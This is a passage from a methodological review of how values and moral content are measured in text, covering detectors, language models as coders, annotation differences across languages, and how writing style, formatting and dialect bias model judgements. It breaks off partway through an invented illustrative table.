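Much of this success comes from the human labels. The annotated sample alone, about 58 documents per language, was enough to find 74 per cent of the significant differences. Hand-coding those documents was therefore a better way to find differences than counting the detector's labels on the test texts, although its average error was slightly larger (1.34 points). The detector adds information about the new texts, which the annotators haven't labelled. For instance, it can detect that the new Dutch articles express more security than the annotated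 ones.

The advantage disappears if the annotated samples are small. With about 22 documents per language, prediction-powered inference detected 60 per cent of the significant differences, compared with 51 per cent for counts. With about six per language, it did worse than counts. It also gave no improvement for genre comparisons, where counts were already accurate.

### Topic, word lists and context as extra inputs

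A detector might make fewer errors if it had more information than a single sentence. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested adding scores from word lists, the mixture of topics in the sentence, and the two preceding sentences. Most of these inputs gave small or inconsistent gains, and some made detection much worse. Yeste and Rosso tested such inputs again in their study of counting, with a tuned threshold, and the average F1 changed by at most 0.003.

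One large gain came in distinguishing values that focus on society from values that focus on oneself, where adding word lists and the names of people and organisations as inputs raised F1 from 0.43 to 0.57. Yeste and Rosso suggest that these inputs pick up references to social groups and institutions. If so, the detector improved by using vocabulary that usually accompanies social values, which could mislead it when a text mentions many institutions for some other reason.

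Context helps if there is enough of it and the model can learn to use it. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, by the same two researchers, reports that giving trained classifiers as much of the surrounding document as would fit raised F1 by 0.025 for a smaller model and 0.038 for a larger one. Two sentences on either side helped the smaller model but lowered the larger one's F1 from 0.242 to 0.207. Hedonism, tradition and face were among the values that gained most from the whole document, and they often depend on a situation the sentence doesn't describe. Prompted language models did not consistently benefit.

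Yeste and Rosso also added short definitions of values, which a program chose for their similarity to the text. With whole documents, these definitions raised the smaller classifier's F1 from 0.285 to 0.314, but definitions picked at random raised it to 0.311. The classifier apparently benefited from seeing value definitions whether or not they were relevant to the text.

The added definitions could also cause the error they were meant to prevent, which Yeste and Rosso describe as mistaking relevance to a topic for the expression of a value. In one article, an official concedes that irregular migration needs better handling, and the experts labelled the sentence as being about rules. Without definitions, the classifier assigned the same label. With a definition of societal security attached to the article, it also assigned that value.

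Schwartz's theory can also serve as extra information. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, adjusted a classifier's final labels to favour values that are neighbours on Schwartz's circle and discourage combinations of opposites. The labels fitted the theory better, but F1 did not improve. Texts can mention opposing values together, so a better fit to the circle is not evidence of fewer errors.

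These studies evaluate detectors by F1 on single sentences and do not compare groups. An input that reveals the genre could raise F1 but make the comparison between manifestos and news worse, because the detector could learn to predict values more often in manifestos.

### Differences between texts, teams and translations

A more basic problem with the language comparisons is that the experts' labels are not equivalent across languages. Annotators found a value in 30 per cent of the French and English sentences but in 86 per cent of the Hebrew ones. The Hebrew texts are unlikely to express values nearly three times as often. The Hebrew team may have used a looser standard for what counts as a value, and its articles also covered a different mix of topics.

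Prediction-powered inference can't remove this problem, because it corrects the detector towards each team's labels. If the French and Hebrew teams had labelled translations of the same article, and one had marked three times as many sentences as the other, the method would reproduce that difference. The 86 per cent success rate therefore measures agreement with nine separate teams, and some of the differences the method recovers may come from the annotators' habits.

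Yeste and Rosso partly accounted for differences between annotation teams by comparing each value's share of all value mentions. This removes the effect of a team's general tendency to mark many or few sentences, but not its preference for particular values, such as labelling as security what another team would label as concern for others. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared similar passages across languages and had the team leaders review conflicting labels, but this step did not change the number of annotations. A direct test would need at least two teams to label the same texts independently.

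The comparison between manifestos and news is safer because each team labelled both genres. Comparing manifestos only with news in the same language gave almost the same ranking of differences (correlation 0.98). The main weakness is that the test texts include only 56 manifesto excerpts.

Machine translation adds another difference between languages, because the annotators read the original texts but the detector was given English translations of every text not written in English. Translation can lose polite forms and idioms, which might remove some misleading cues of register but also some of the value content that the annotators saw. The two highest-scoring teams in the competition used the original texts and reached F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.35, while the best entries using the translations reached 0.28. Differences between their models may explain part of the gap. The Hebrew texts were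 also translated with a different program from the one used for the other seven translated languages. A difference between Hebrew and French in the detector's counts could therefore come from the articles, the annotators who labelled them or the software that translated them.

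## Language models as coders of values

Researchers can prompt a language model to label values in text instead of training a detector. They usually check the model by comparing a sample of its labels with those of human coders. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that this check establishes only reliability, because a model can produce the same labels as people without testing for the value.

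Pita uses the term "shortcut" for a model's reliance on surface features that merely accompany the construct. Suppose that in a sample of posts, nearly everyone who mentions suffering also urges people to relieve it. A model that labels any mention of suffering as care will mostly agree with the human coders on those posts, but it will mislabel hospital records that describe suffering without urging anyone to relieve it. Pita's broader term, "theory-naive coding", covers any labeling that bypasses the components specified by the construct's theory, which can happen even when the coder has a long codebook.

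Human coders can take the same shortcut. In a study by Matz and colleagues that Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters judged attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negations as a sign of rejection, although negations weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Researchers who code values rarely have an outcome like this to check against, so they would probably not notice a mistake that the model and the human coders share.

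### Errors that follow the interviewee

Pita's best evidence is a study of interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their eldest child. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses 2,407 interviews, 789 of which trained sociologists had coded. The nineteen codes cover concrete ambitions, such as a career, and less tangible aspirations, such as living with dignity or leading a religious life. Coding an aspiration is similar to coding a Schwartz value.

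The team compared three language models with small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes. They gave the models detailed instructions and four worked examples for each code, and asked them to explain each answer. The classifiers still did better, with an average F1 of 0.54, against 0.41 for ChatGPT and less than 0.30 for two versions of Llama 2. ChatGPT also overused most codes, some more than others. The sociologists coded secular aspirations 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but ChatGPT coded them about three times as often, which would make these parents seem far more secular than they were.

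Ashwin and colleagues then tested whether each method's errors were related to the interviewees' characteristics, such as refugee status, sex and education. The trained classifiers' errors were related to these characteristics in one of the nineteen codes, about what chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The best language model's errors were related to them in ten codes, according to Pita, who cites the later journal version. For example, low educational ambition was more common among refugees than among their neighbours in the sociologists' codes, but not in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's codes suggested instead that parents had low ambitions more often for sons, but the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this.

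Pita infers that the model was responding to wording that varies with refugee status, but acknowledges that the study doesn't identify the mechanism. Translation could also be the cause, because the Rohingya interviews were translated into Bengali and then, by machine, into English, so some refugees' words passed through an extra language. The classifiers may have performed better because they were trained on answers from these same people. Better performance doesn't prove that they measure ambition, since they could be using shortcuts that work equally well for both groups. The language models in this study are several generations old.

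### When worked examples reverse the error

In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT label 2,983 social media posts for moral foundations. With only instructions, ChatGPT reached an F1 of 0.22, while a word-counting program reached 0.27. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised ChatGPT's score to 0.32, and training it on labelled posts raised the score to 0.53. BERT, also trained on labelled posts, reached 0.48.

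Adding the examples to the prompt also reversed the direction of ChatGPT's errors. Its odds of calling a post moral had been more than ten times those of the human raters, but with the examples its odds of calling a post non-moral were almost twice theirs. Pita reports from the same study that, without the examples, ChatGPT applied the authority label to 96 per cent more posts than people did, and with them to 38 per cent fewer.

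A model whose errors reverse in this way could still be measuring authority, so Pita's conclusion that it isn't doesn't follow. The worked examples may simply have changed how much evidence ChatGPT required before it answered yes. Changing the threshold of the ValueEval'24 detector also turned undercounting into overcounting, although its probabilities stayed the same. This explanation would also fit an experiment by Min and colleagues, cited by Pita, in which giving the worked examples random labels lowered performance by at most 5 per cent. The models apparently learned little from the examples about what the labels meant. Even if the examples changed only the amount of evidence required, two teams with different prompts can't compare their counts.

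Poor performance is a better reason to doubt the authority labels. In another study that Pita cites, the best human annotator reached an F1 of 0.67 for authority against the other coders, while the best language model reached 0.25. Overall accuracy can be high despite such failures when few texts express a foundation. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (2024) reports that GPT models were right about each moral foundation in 90 to 98 per cent of 16,123 Reddit comments. Yet GPT-4's F1 for care was 0.53, and by Pita's account GPT-4 found only about 15 per cent of the comments that people had marked for authority.

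### Grain calibration

Pita's proposed remedy, grain calibration, replaces the single question "Does this text express care?" with several smaller ones. The researcher splits the construct into the components that its theory requires, and the "grain" is how fine this split is. Each component becomes a yes/no question that the model can answer from the words of the text. The model must quote the words that justify each answer, and a stated rule then combines the answers into a label.

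Pita's questions for care are whether the text refers to suffering or vulnerability, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes an evaluative stance towards the suffering. The table gives the answers for an invented sentence that expresses care and for one that only reports an injury.

| Question | "Nobody should leave a dog tied up in the snow" | "The vet treated the dog for frostbite" |
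|---|---|---|
| Suffering or vulnerability? | Yes: "tied up in the snow" | Yes: "frostbite" |
| A sentient being's welfare? | Yes: "a dog" | Yes: "the dog" |
| Evaluative stance? | Yes: "Nobody should" | No |

For constructs that are either present or absent, Pita suggests logistic regression as the rule, with weights fitted to human codes. With invented weights, it might be

s = −5 + 2 × (suffering) + 2 × (welfare) + 2 × (stance)

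probability of care = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)),

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first sentence gives s = 1 and a probability of 73 per cent, so it counts as care. The second gives s = −1 and 27 per cent, so it doesn't.

The researcher then compares the weights with the theory. If nearly all the weight had fallen on the first question, the rule would count both sentences as care just for mentioning suffering. The researcher would see this in the weights, rewrite the questions and fit the rule again. If two questions almost always get the same answer, the split was probably badly chosen. If the single prompt agrees with the human coders much better than the rule does, the prompt is probably using something that the components leave out.

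Nobody has yet shown that this works. Pita's paper contains no new data and leaves a demonstration on moral foundations to a later one. Some results suggest that asking smaller questions improves accuracy. In the speed-dating study, splitting the judgement into parts roughly doubled the variation that the model's predictions explained. Abdurahman and colleagues found that ChatGPT inferred people's attitudes from their essays better when it predicted their answers to each questionnaire item than when it estimated the total score. Neither result shows that the model used the right components.

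A model can still decide on an answer first and find a quotation afterwards. It can also take a different shortcut on each small question, such as answering yes to the question about stance whenever the word "should" appears. The weights are fitted to human codes, so if the coders went by vocabulary, the fitted rule would too. Pita's safeguard is that such weights would contradict the theory, but this helps only if the researcher then doubts the coders rather than the theory. Separate answers would still be useful for comparing groups, because if a model overcounted care in one forum, a researcher could find out which question was responsible.

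### Evidence that models recognise values

Models sometimes match the average human judgement better than individual people do. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a test on 4,503 Twitter posts that at least four people had rated for Schwartz values. The model's root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses, was 1.45 points from the consensus, against 1.74 for individual annotators. But one person's rating reflects that person's quirks as well as the post, so a model that gives moderate ratings can come closer to the average without being better at identifying the values in the posts. *Whose Values?* predicts individual readers' ratings instead of the average.

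*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test of which values models mistake for one another. Twenty models each picked the three values expressed most clearly in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten Schwartz values. The models were given only the names of the values, not definitions. A model's first choice was right 68.3 per cent of the time, and the right value was among its three choices 89.2 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9 per cent with its first choice.

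When a model's first choice was wrong, it was a neighbour of the right value on Schwartz's circle in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent expected by chance, given how often each model used each label. Many confusions ran mainly in one direction. For example, models labelled 29.5 per cent of universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9 per cent of benevolence texts as universalism.

Chetvergov and colleagues also examined the 62 texts on which at least half the models made the same one of six common errors.

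| Right value | Models' label | Texts | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 23 | Concern for everyone became care for particular people |
| Conformity | Security | 11 | The safety that a rule brings replaced the rule |
| Security | Power | 9 | Protection looked like dominance |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 9 | Pleasure outweighed novelty |
| Tradition | Conformity | 8 | An inherited custom became obedience |
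| Achievement | Self-direction | 2 | Working independently outweighed the goal |

They conclude that the errors involve scope, authority and agency more than isolated words. If so, the models are responding to the situation described but missing a fine distinction, which is a less serious error than counting "lead" as a power word. But in the audit, people only read the texts and classified the apparent causes. Nobody changed a word to see whether the label changed, and an explanation such as "pleasure outweighed novelty" could easily describe a reaction to words for pleasure.

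The choice of texts also makes the test less informative about shortcuts. To find clear examples, the team had two models label 43,165 candidates, kept only the 14,516 (about a third) on which the models agreed, and then took the highest-scoring texts for each value. Texts whose vocabulary suggests the right value would pass this filter easily, while misleading vocabulary would tend to get a text excluded, or included with the wrong label if both models made the same mistake.

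Human checks identified some of the wrong labels. Two people independently chose a value for each text. At least one chose the models' label for 95 per cent of the texts, but both did so for only 61 per cent. The 20 models' accuracy was slightly higher, at 70.6 per cent, on the texts where both people agreed with the label. The labels are therefore mostly defensible, but the checks could not restore the harder texts that the filter had removed.

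### Generative Psychometrics for Values

ValueLlama, one of the two models that chose the Russian texts, comes from Generative Psychometrics for Values, a method that rewrites a text before scoring it. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) base the method on the idea that people notice and describe what matters to them. Given plans for a new park, for example, someone who values pleasure will think of the recreation it offers, and someone who values economy will think of its cost.

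GPT-3.5 first turns a blog post or other long text into short, self-contained statements, which Ye and colleagues call perceptions. ValueLlama, a version of the small model Llama-3-8B that they trained for this purpose, then estimates whether each perception is relevant to a value, and whether it supports or opposes it. If the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the perception takes a side, its score is

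score = probability of support − probability of opposition.

For example, a perception with a 90 per cent chance of supporting benevolence and a 2 per cent chance of opposing it scores 0.88. A person's score for a value is the average over the perceptions scored for that value. As with the Reddit stance scores, how often the person mentions the value doesn't affect the score.

On 200 statements about values that were not in its training data, ValueLlama classified relevance correctly 90 per cent of the time and support or opposition 91.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8 and 87.5 per cent. Always answering "supports" would have been right for 73 per cent of the statements. These came from a collection of psychological inventories and, unlike most blog posts, were written to express a value clearly.

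Ye and colleagues say their method is better than the Personal Values Dictionary, and illustrate this with one invented diary entry. The diarist hands some found money to a police officer, has a friendly classmate whose goal is to be a pilot, and hopes to do well in an exam. The dictionary counts "money" towards power and "goal" towards self-direction, though the goal is the classmate's. The new method links handing over the money to benevolence and hoping to do well in the exam to achievement. It clearly does better on this entry, but an example chosen to show a dictionary's weaknesses can't establish how the two compare on ordinary texts.

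The evidence from 791 real blogs is much weaker. When Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on the four broad groups of values, such as openness to change, the correlations between matching groups were only 0.04 to 0.09. They treat these correlations as support for the new method because they are positive, but correlations so close to zero mean the two methods measure almost entirely different things. The dictionary could be at fault, since its scores barely match people's self-reports, but then agreement with it would not have supported the new method either. The team had no questionnaire answers from the bloggers. Its other evidence includes small differences between men and women in the expected direction, which could reflect the subjects they write about.

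Rewriting the text first might remove some confounds, since the perceptions are all in similar plain English whatever the style of the original. It can also add value content. The diary states only that the author found money and gave it to an officer, but GPT-3.5's version begins "Acting generously", and ValueLlama then scores this as benevolence. Handing in lost property could equally be rule-following, which would count as conformity, but the perception ValueLlama receives already contains GPT-3.5's interpretation. Annotators found that the perceptions met the team's standards in over 85 per cent of cases, but the annotators had similar backgrounds, as Ye and colleagues note.

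The team also applied the method to the output of 17 language models. The resulting correlations between values resembled Schwartz's circle much more closely than those from questionnaire answers did. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may be because ValueLlama learned how values are related and its scores reflect those relationships. If so, the circle comes partly from ValueLlama itself and is poor evidence about the 17 models.

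### The same score five times

Prompted models can be very consistent and still miss what a researcher wants to measure. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation. The organisations and individuals who wrote them had also answered a survey, so the researchers could compare the submissions with the concern that respondents reported about safety, rights and the explainability of AI systems. These are concerns about a policy and not basic values, but value researchers seldom get to make this kind of comparison.

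A language model scored each submission from 0 to 5, and the scores from five separate runs correlated above 0.99 with one another. The scores' correlations with the survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The rights score correlated almost as strongly with survey answers about explainability (0.16) as with those about rights, so it also failed the discriminant test.

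Much of the gap probably arises because the prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who mentioned safety was concerned about it, so a mention did little to distinguish mild concern from strong concern. The presence of a value differs from its priority in the same way. The setting also matters, since business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey, relative to other respondents, and public authorities expressed less. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth, because public writing and private answers may be informative about different things. More runs of the model, beyond the first five, would not have revealed the difference between the submissions and the survey.

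### Different models, different scores

Switching to a different model can change scores more than running the same model again. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different companies the same 1,946 transcripts of executives answering questions about their firms' earnings. The definitions, scales and instructions were identical, so the differences did not come from changes in format or tone, which can also affect scores. Across thirteen measures, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.52. The correlation was 0.85 for sentiment, which is how positive the language is, but only 0.32 for integrity, the measure in the set that most resembles a value.

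One disagreement was over a call in which managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 for political risk and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs in its explanation but gave the call 0. Both identified the topic but differed over whether it counted as political risk. Two models could differ in the same way over whether a post about church attendance expresses tradition.

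The models' stated confidence did not help identify the reliable scores. When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the calls on which both models were relatively confident, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Averaging the scores of all seven models gave stable rankings for ten of the thirteen measures, but stable score levels for only five. These were inexpensive models from late 2025. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but still substantially.

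The Russian recognition study found similar differences for values. One model labelled 71 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while another labelled 66 per cent of the stimulation texts as hedonism. If a researcher switched from the first model to the second, a population could seem to shift from stimulation to hedonism.

### Too much Openness to Change

Averaging several models can't remove an error that most of them share. In the Russian study, the 20 models together overstated the share of texts expressing openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated the share expressing conservation by 3.0. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, found the same tendency when they compared GPT-4's labels with three experts' labels for posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network.

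They counted the posts for which GPT-4 chose at least one of the four broad groups of values but none that the experts had chosen. GPT-4 assigned openness to change to 10 per cent of the posts that the experts had placed in self-transcendence, 10 per cent of those in conservation and 8 per cent of those in self-enhancement. It assigned other groups to only about 4 per cent of the posts that the experts had placed in openness to change.

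These errors recurred in posts on certain subjects. When one person wrote "I really, really, really want to be healthy," the experts coded it as a wish for security, while GPT-4 apparently coded it as self-improvement. GPT-4 also tended to assign personal growth to posts by exhausted people trying to cope and to posts about attachment to others. This reading is common in self-help writing, and the model may have learned it there, but Milkova and Rudnev did not test this.

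The experts' labels are also uncertain. When the experts judged one value at a time, their agreement was only 0.30 by Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for several raters, while five runs of GPT-4 agreed at 0.65. By majority vote across those runs, GPT-4 marked 89 per cent of the posts in which most experts saw the value, but most experts saw the value in only 44 per cent of the posts it marked. When experts could assign several values to a post, their agreement rose to 0.60, so part of the earlier disagreement came from having to judge one value at a time. Milkova and Rudnev regard some of GPT-4's labels as reasonable alternative readings. Even a reasonable reading, if it consistently favoured openness, would distort a comparison between two groups when one group wrote more often about illness and hardship.

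## Changing the style while keeping the content

GPT-4 may have favoured openness to change because of what the Russian posts were about or because of how people worded them. Comparing its labels with the experts' can't show which. A more direct test is to rewrite a text in a different style, keep its meaning and score it again. If the meaning really is the same, any systematic change in the score comes from the style:

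style effect = score of the rewrite − score of the original.

Suppose a scorer gives "Please don't chuck rubbish in the river" a 2 for conformity and "Kindly refrain from depositing refuse in the river" a 4. The formal style apparently added 2 points. The made-up table of four stories separated wording from plot in the same way.

Comparing one pair of texts proves little, because a prompted model may score the same text differently the next time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports how four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 personal dilemmas from Reddit. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. But the models also gave different verdicts when rerun on 4 to 13 per cent of the unedited dilemmas, so most of those changes were probably noise. Retelling the dilemma from another point of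 view changed 24.3 per cent of the verdicts, which is too many for noise to explain.

### Rewrites that change the meaning

The test's main weakness is that a rewrite may change more than style. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked language models to polish messages without changing their meaning. A classifier then rated the originals and the polished versions for toxicity. In one example, a hostile comment's rating fell from 0.93 to 0.01 and a milder one's from 0.33 to 0.04, so the hostile comment ended up rated lower. With Llama-3.1-8B as the polisher, the ratings kept only 42 per cent of their original correlation with human judgements. Retraining the classifier on polished text recovered only 39 per cent of the loss, which suggests that most of the information was gone.

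The polished messages were still about the same topics, and a classifier could still tell positive messages from negative ones, so a check limited to topic and sentiment would have passed them. But contempt for other people is surely part of what a text shows about its writer's values, so a value scorer might be right to rate the polished comment differently. Translating the messages into German and back did much less damage, changing 21 per cent of the words and keeping 89 to 100 per cent of the signal for toxicity, politeness and the other social qualities tested.

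Researchers check rewrites with automated measures of similarity or factual consistency, and sometimes with human reviewers. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten dilemmas. Both thought all of them preserved the central conflict, and 94 per cent passed all five checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording. A change in point of view can still matter, because a reader may discount a narrator's own account of a quarrel but believe the same account from an outsider.

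### SciStyleBench: restyled research ideas

The most thorough of these tests concerns scientific ideas. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, wanted to know whether language models judge research proposals by their content or their presentation. They took ideas from 600 papers at two AI conferences and had the model DeepSeek-V3 write variants of each. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, has 15 versions per idea:

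- Three are controls: the original text, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
- Five change only the style. They make the text longer, more visionary or more confident, or stress its novelty or its practical uses.
- Three change the substance, by removing the supporting detail, adding logical flaws or adding useful information.
- Four are mixtures, such as a flawed idea stated with great confidence.

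The versions with different substance matter as much as the restyled ones, because a judge that gave every idea the same score would be useless even though style had no effect on its scores.

Ji and colleagues therefore use three measures. The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled version and the paraphrase, across five criteria such as novelty and clarity. (Their formula first subtracts the plain version's score from both, which cancels out.) For example, if novelty and clarity were the only criteria, and the paraphrase got 6 and 7 while the visionary version got 7 and 6, the index would be (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1, although the average score would be the same. The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the version with better substance higher. The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in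 plain language outscores a weak one in persuasive language.

The table averages the results for four general-purpose models, each tested with no background literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers retrieved for the particular idea.

| Method | Style bias | Substance recognition | Strong plain idea wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Telling the judge to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
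| Adding notes on style from a language model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Adding notes from a trained style detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

An ordinary judge preferred the strong, plainly written idea only slightly more than half the time. That is poor, but it isn't the same as guessing, because a tie counts as a failure. The style bias index uses absolute differences, so random variation between scores raises it even if the judge has no preference for any style. The criterion most affected was clarity, which is partly a matter of style.

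Style also affected which ideas ranked highest. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the result with the ranking of the plain versions. On average, 4.6 per cent of the top five and 15.9 per cent of the top 30 (about five ideas) changed. A style that helped every idea equally would not have changed the ranking, so these changes come from styles that help some ideas more than others, or from noise.

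The proposed remedy, the trained detector, gives the judge a description of the text's style, its distance from neutral, and instructions on what not to reward. This made the judges much better at recognising substance but did little to reduce their sensitivity to style. In the published results for individual judges, the style bias fell in six of the twelve combinations of model and background and rose in the other six. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the most erratic judge, the average bias would have risen from 0.43 to 0.46. The detector also learned to recognise the benchmark's kinds of style, so it may do worse on others.

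The measures should be read together. One model trained specifically to review papers had a style bias of only 0.078 when it was given papers from the same field as background, but it never scored the better idea higher, so it had apparently stopped distinguishing between ideas.

Two annotators checked 320 pairs and found that 93.1 per cent kept the scientific substance and 90.9 per cent seemed equally good. The version that combined visionary language with claims of novelty and usefulness scored lowest, at 87.5 and 82.5 per cent respectively. The strongest changes of style were therefore the most likely to change the content, so some of the measured bias may be a correct response to a different idea.

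### Formatting and confident wording

Formatting is easier to change without changing the meaning. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, four of the models chose the formatted answer 73 to 97 per cent of the time, even though they could call a tie. GPT-4o chose it 53 per cent of the time, and human annotators 57 per cent. Swapping the order of the answers showed that position wasn't the cause.

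The human figure is uncertain because it comes from two annotators, one of them Soumik, who agreed on only 53 per cent of the pairs. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The preference was weakest for creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 had none, so this bias may affect stories less than technical answers. Researchers who compare a chatbot's bulleted replies with people's forum posts should still remove the formatting first, because doing so takes almost no effort.

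The effect of confident wording is harder to interpret. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in more and less confident language. Six models reviewed each version separately, and all six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0 per cent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 per cent only in the hedged one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 5.6 and 1.0 per cent.

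The same experiment included rewrites with features typical of native and non-native English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also changed its decision on 16 per cent of the papers between those versions, but about equally in both directions. Some of the changed decisions in the confidence test must also be noise, so the evidence of bias is the imbalance between 21.0 and 2.8 per cent rather than the total share of changed decisions.

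The lack of a clear preference for native-like English is informative because the researchers checked that their test could detect one. When they told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the native-like version 4.3 times as often as the other. A test of value scorers could include the same kind of check, using a scorer with a known bias.

The models mostly penalised hedging. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges such as "may" and "likely" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above them. In a further test with three models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores, but adding words like "clearly" to the hedged versions didn't reliably raise theirs.

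It is debatable whether this is a bias. In one published example, a rewrite "preserves the scientific content" in the confident version and "should, as far as possible, preserve" it in the hedged one. These claims differ, and a reviewer could reasonably trust the second less. The researchers checked content automatically, and the hedged versions scored lowest for factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1. Removing the hedges and emphatic words raised the score to 0.935. Values raise the same difficulty, since "children must obey" supports conformity more strongly than "children should probably obey".

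### The same message in another dialect

In the matched-guise technique, which dates from 1960, linguists play listeners the same passage in two accents or languages and ask them to describe the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to text in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. One of their pairs begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in standard American English. They asked 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, what kind of person would say each.

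The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, its top adjectives included "passionate" and "intelligent". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and more often chose the death penalty for them in hypothetical murder cases. Individual features of the dialect, such as "ain't", were enough to trigger the stereotypes. A general bias against non-standard English did not explain the results.

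Hofmann and colleagues also used texts whose meanings did not match, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar to those from the matched texts, and the paper mostly reports the two sets together. However, only the matched texts can isolate the effect of dialect, because differences in topic could explain the results from the others.

Newer models have the same problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, and human translations of them into standard English, for 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap grew when a model saw both versions together, although this did not happen consistently with other versions of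 Llama. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used the same technique to study training on human feedback, also found negative stereotypes when it named the group.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model received one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it received the pair. A bias that seems fixed in one test format can therefore remain in another.

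Inferring someone's values from a post is much like inferring their character, so a model that treats a dialect as a sign of aggression might well score speakers of that dialect higher on power or lower on benevolence, though neither study measured this.

### The few tests on moral scorers

Tests that restyle a text and then score its values seem to be rare. The closest is by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, who trained classifiers to predict people's answers to a moral foundations questionnaire from their writing. After language models polished the texts, the classifiers' F1 fell from 0.640 to 0.578. Guessing would give 0.521, so they lost about half their advantage over chance. They also became more likely to predict strong moral concerns, a medium-sized shift. The writers hadn't changed their minds, so the rewriting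 must have caused this.

Polishing may have added or removed moral content as well as changing the style, though. The labels describe the authors, not what each text expresses. Sourati and colleagues checked the meaning by comparing embeddings, and 87 per cent of the similarity scores were above 0.95, but a score that high doesn't guarantee that a text's attitude stayed the same. In *Secret Keepers* (2024), a forerunner of this study, most of the links between word categories and authors' moral foundations remained after rewriting, but some disappeared, such as the one between religious words and authority.

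Other work is related but does not answer the question. *MoVa* reworded its prompt and got almost the same accuracy, but it did not reword the texts being scored. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the term "vocabulary trap" for cases where incidental wording changes a model's moral verdict. It presents the trap as a hypothesis and describes the matched paraphrases needed to test it.

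The evidence that style sways language models therefore comes mostly from judgements of quality, blame and character. Applying it to value scores is a plausible inference, because researchers often use the same models with similar prompts. But the effect might be smaller for values, since good writing is a legitimate part of a paper's quality but has no obvious relevance to a tradition score. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) also suggests some caution, because it found that irrelevant additions to a dilemma shifted the models' verdicts but typically changed the average moral-foundation scores of their answers by less than 2 per cent. Official language, however, might have a larger effect on conformity scores.

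### A stress test for value scorers

A version of SciStyleBench for values would need texts that take opposite stances in the same style, and texts that take the same stance in several styles. The scores in this table are invented, on a scale from −1 (against obedience) to +1 (for it):

| | Plain | Official | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
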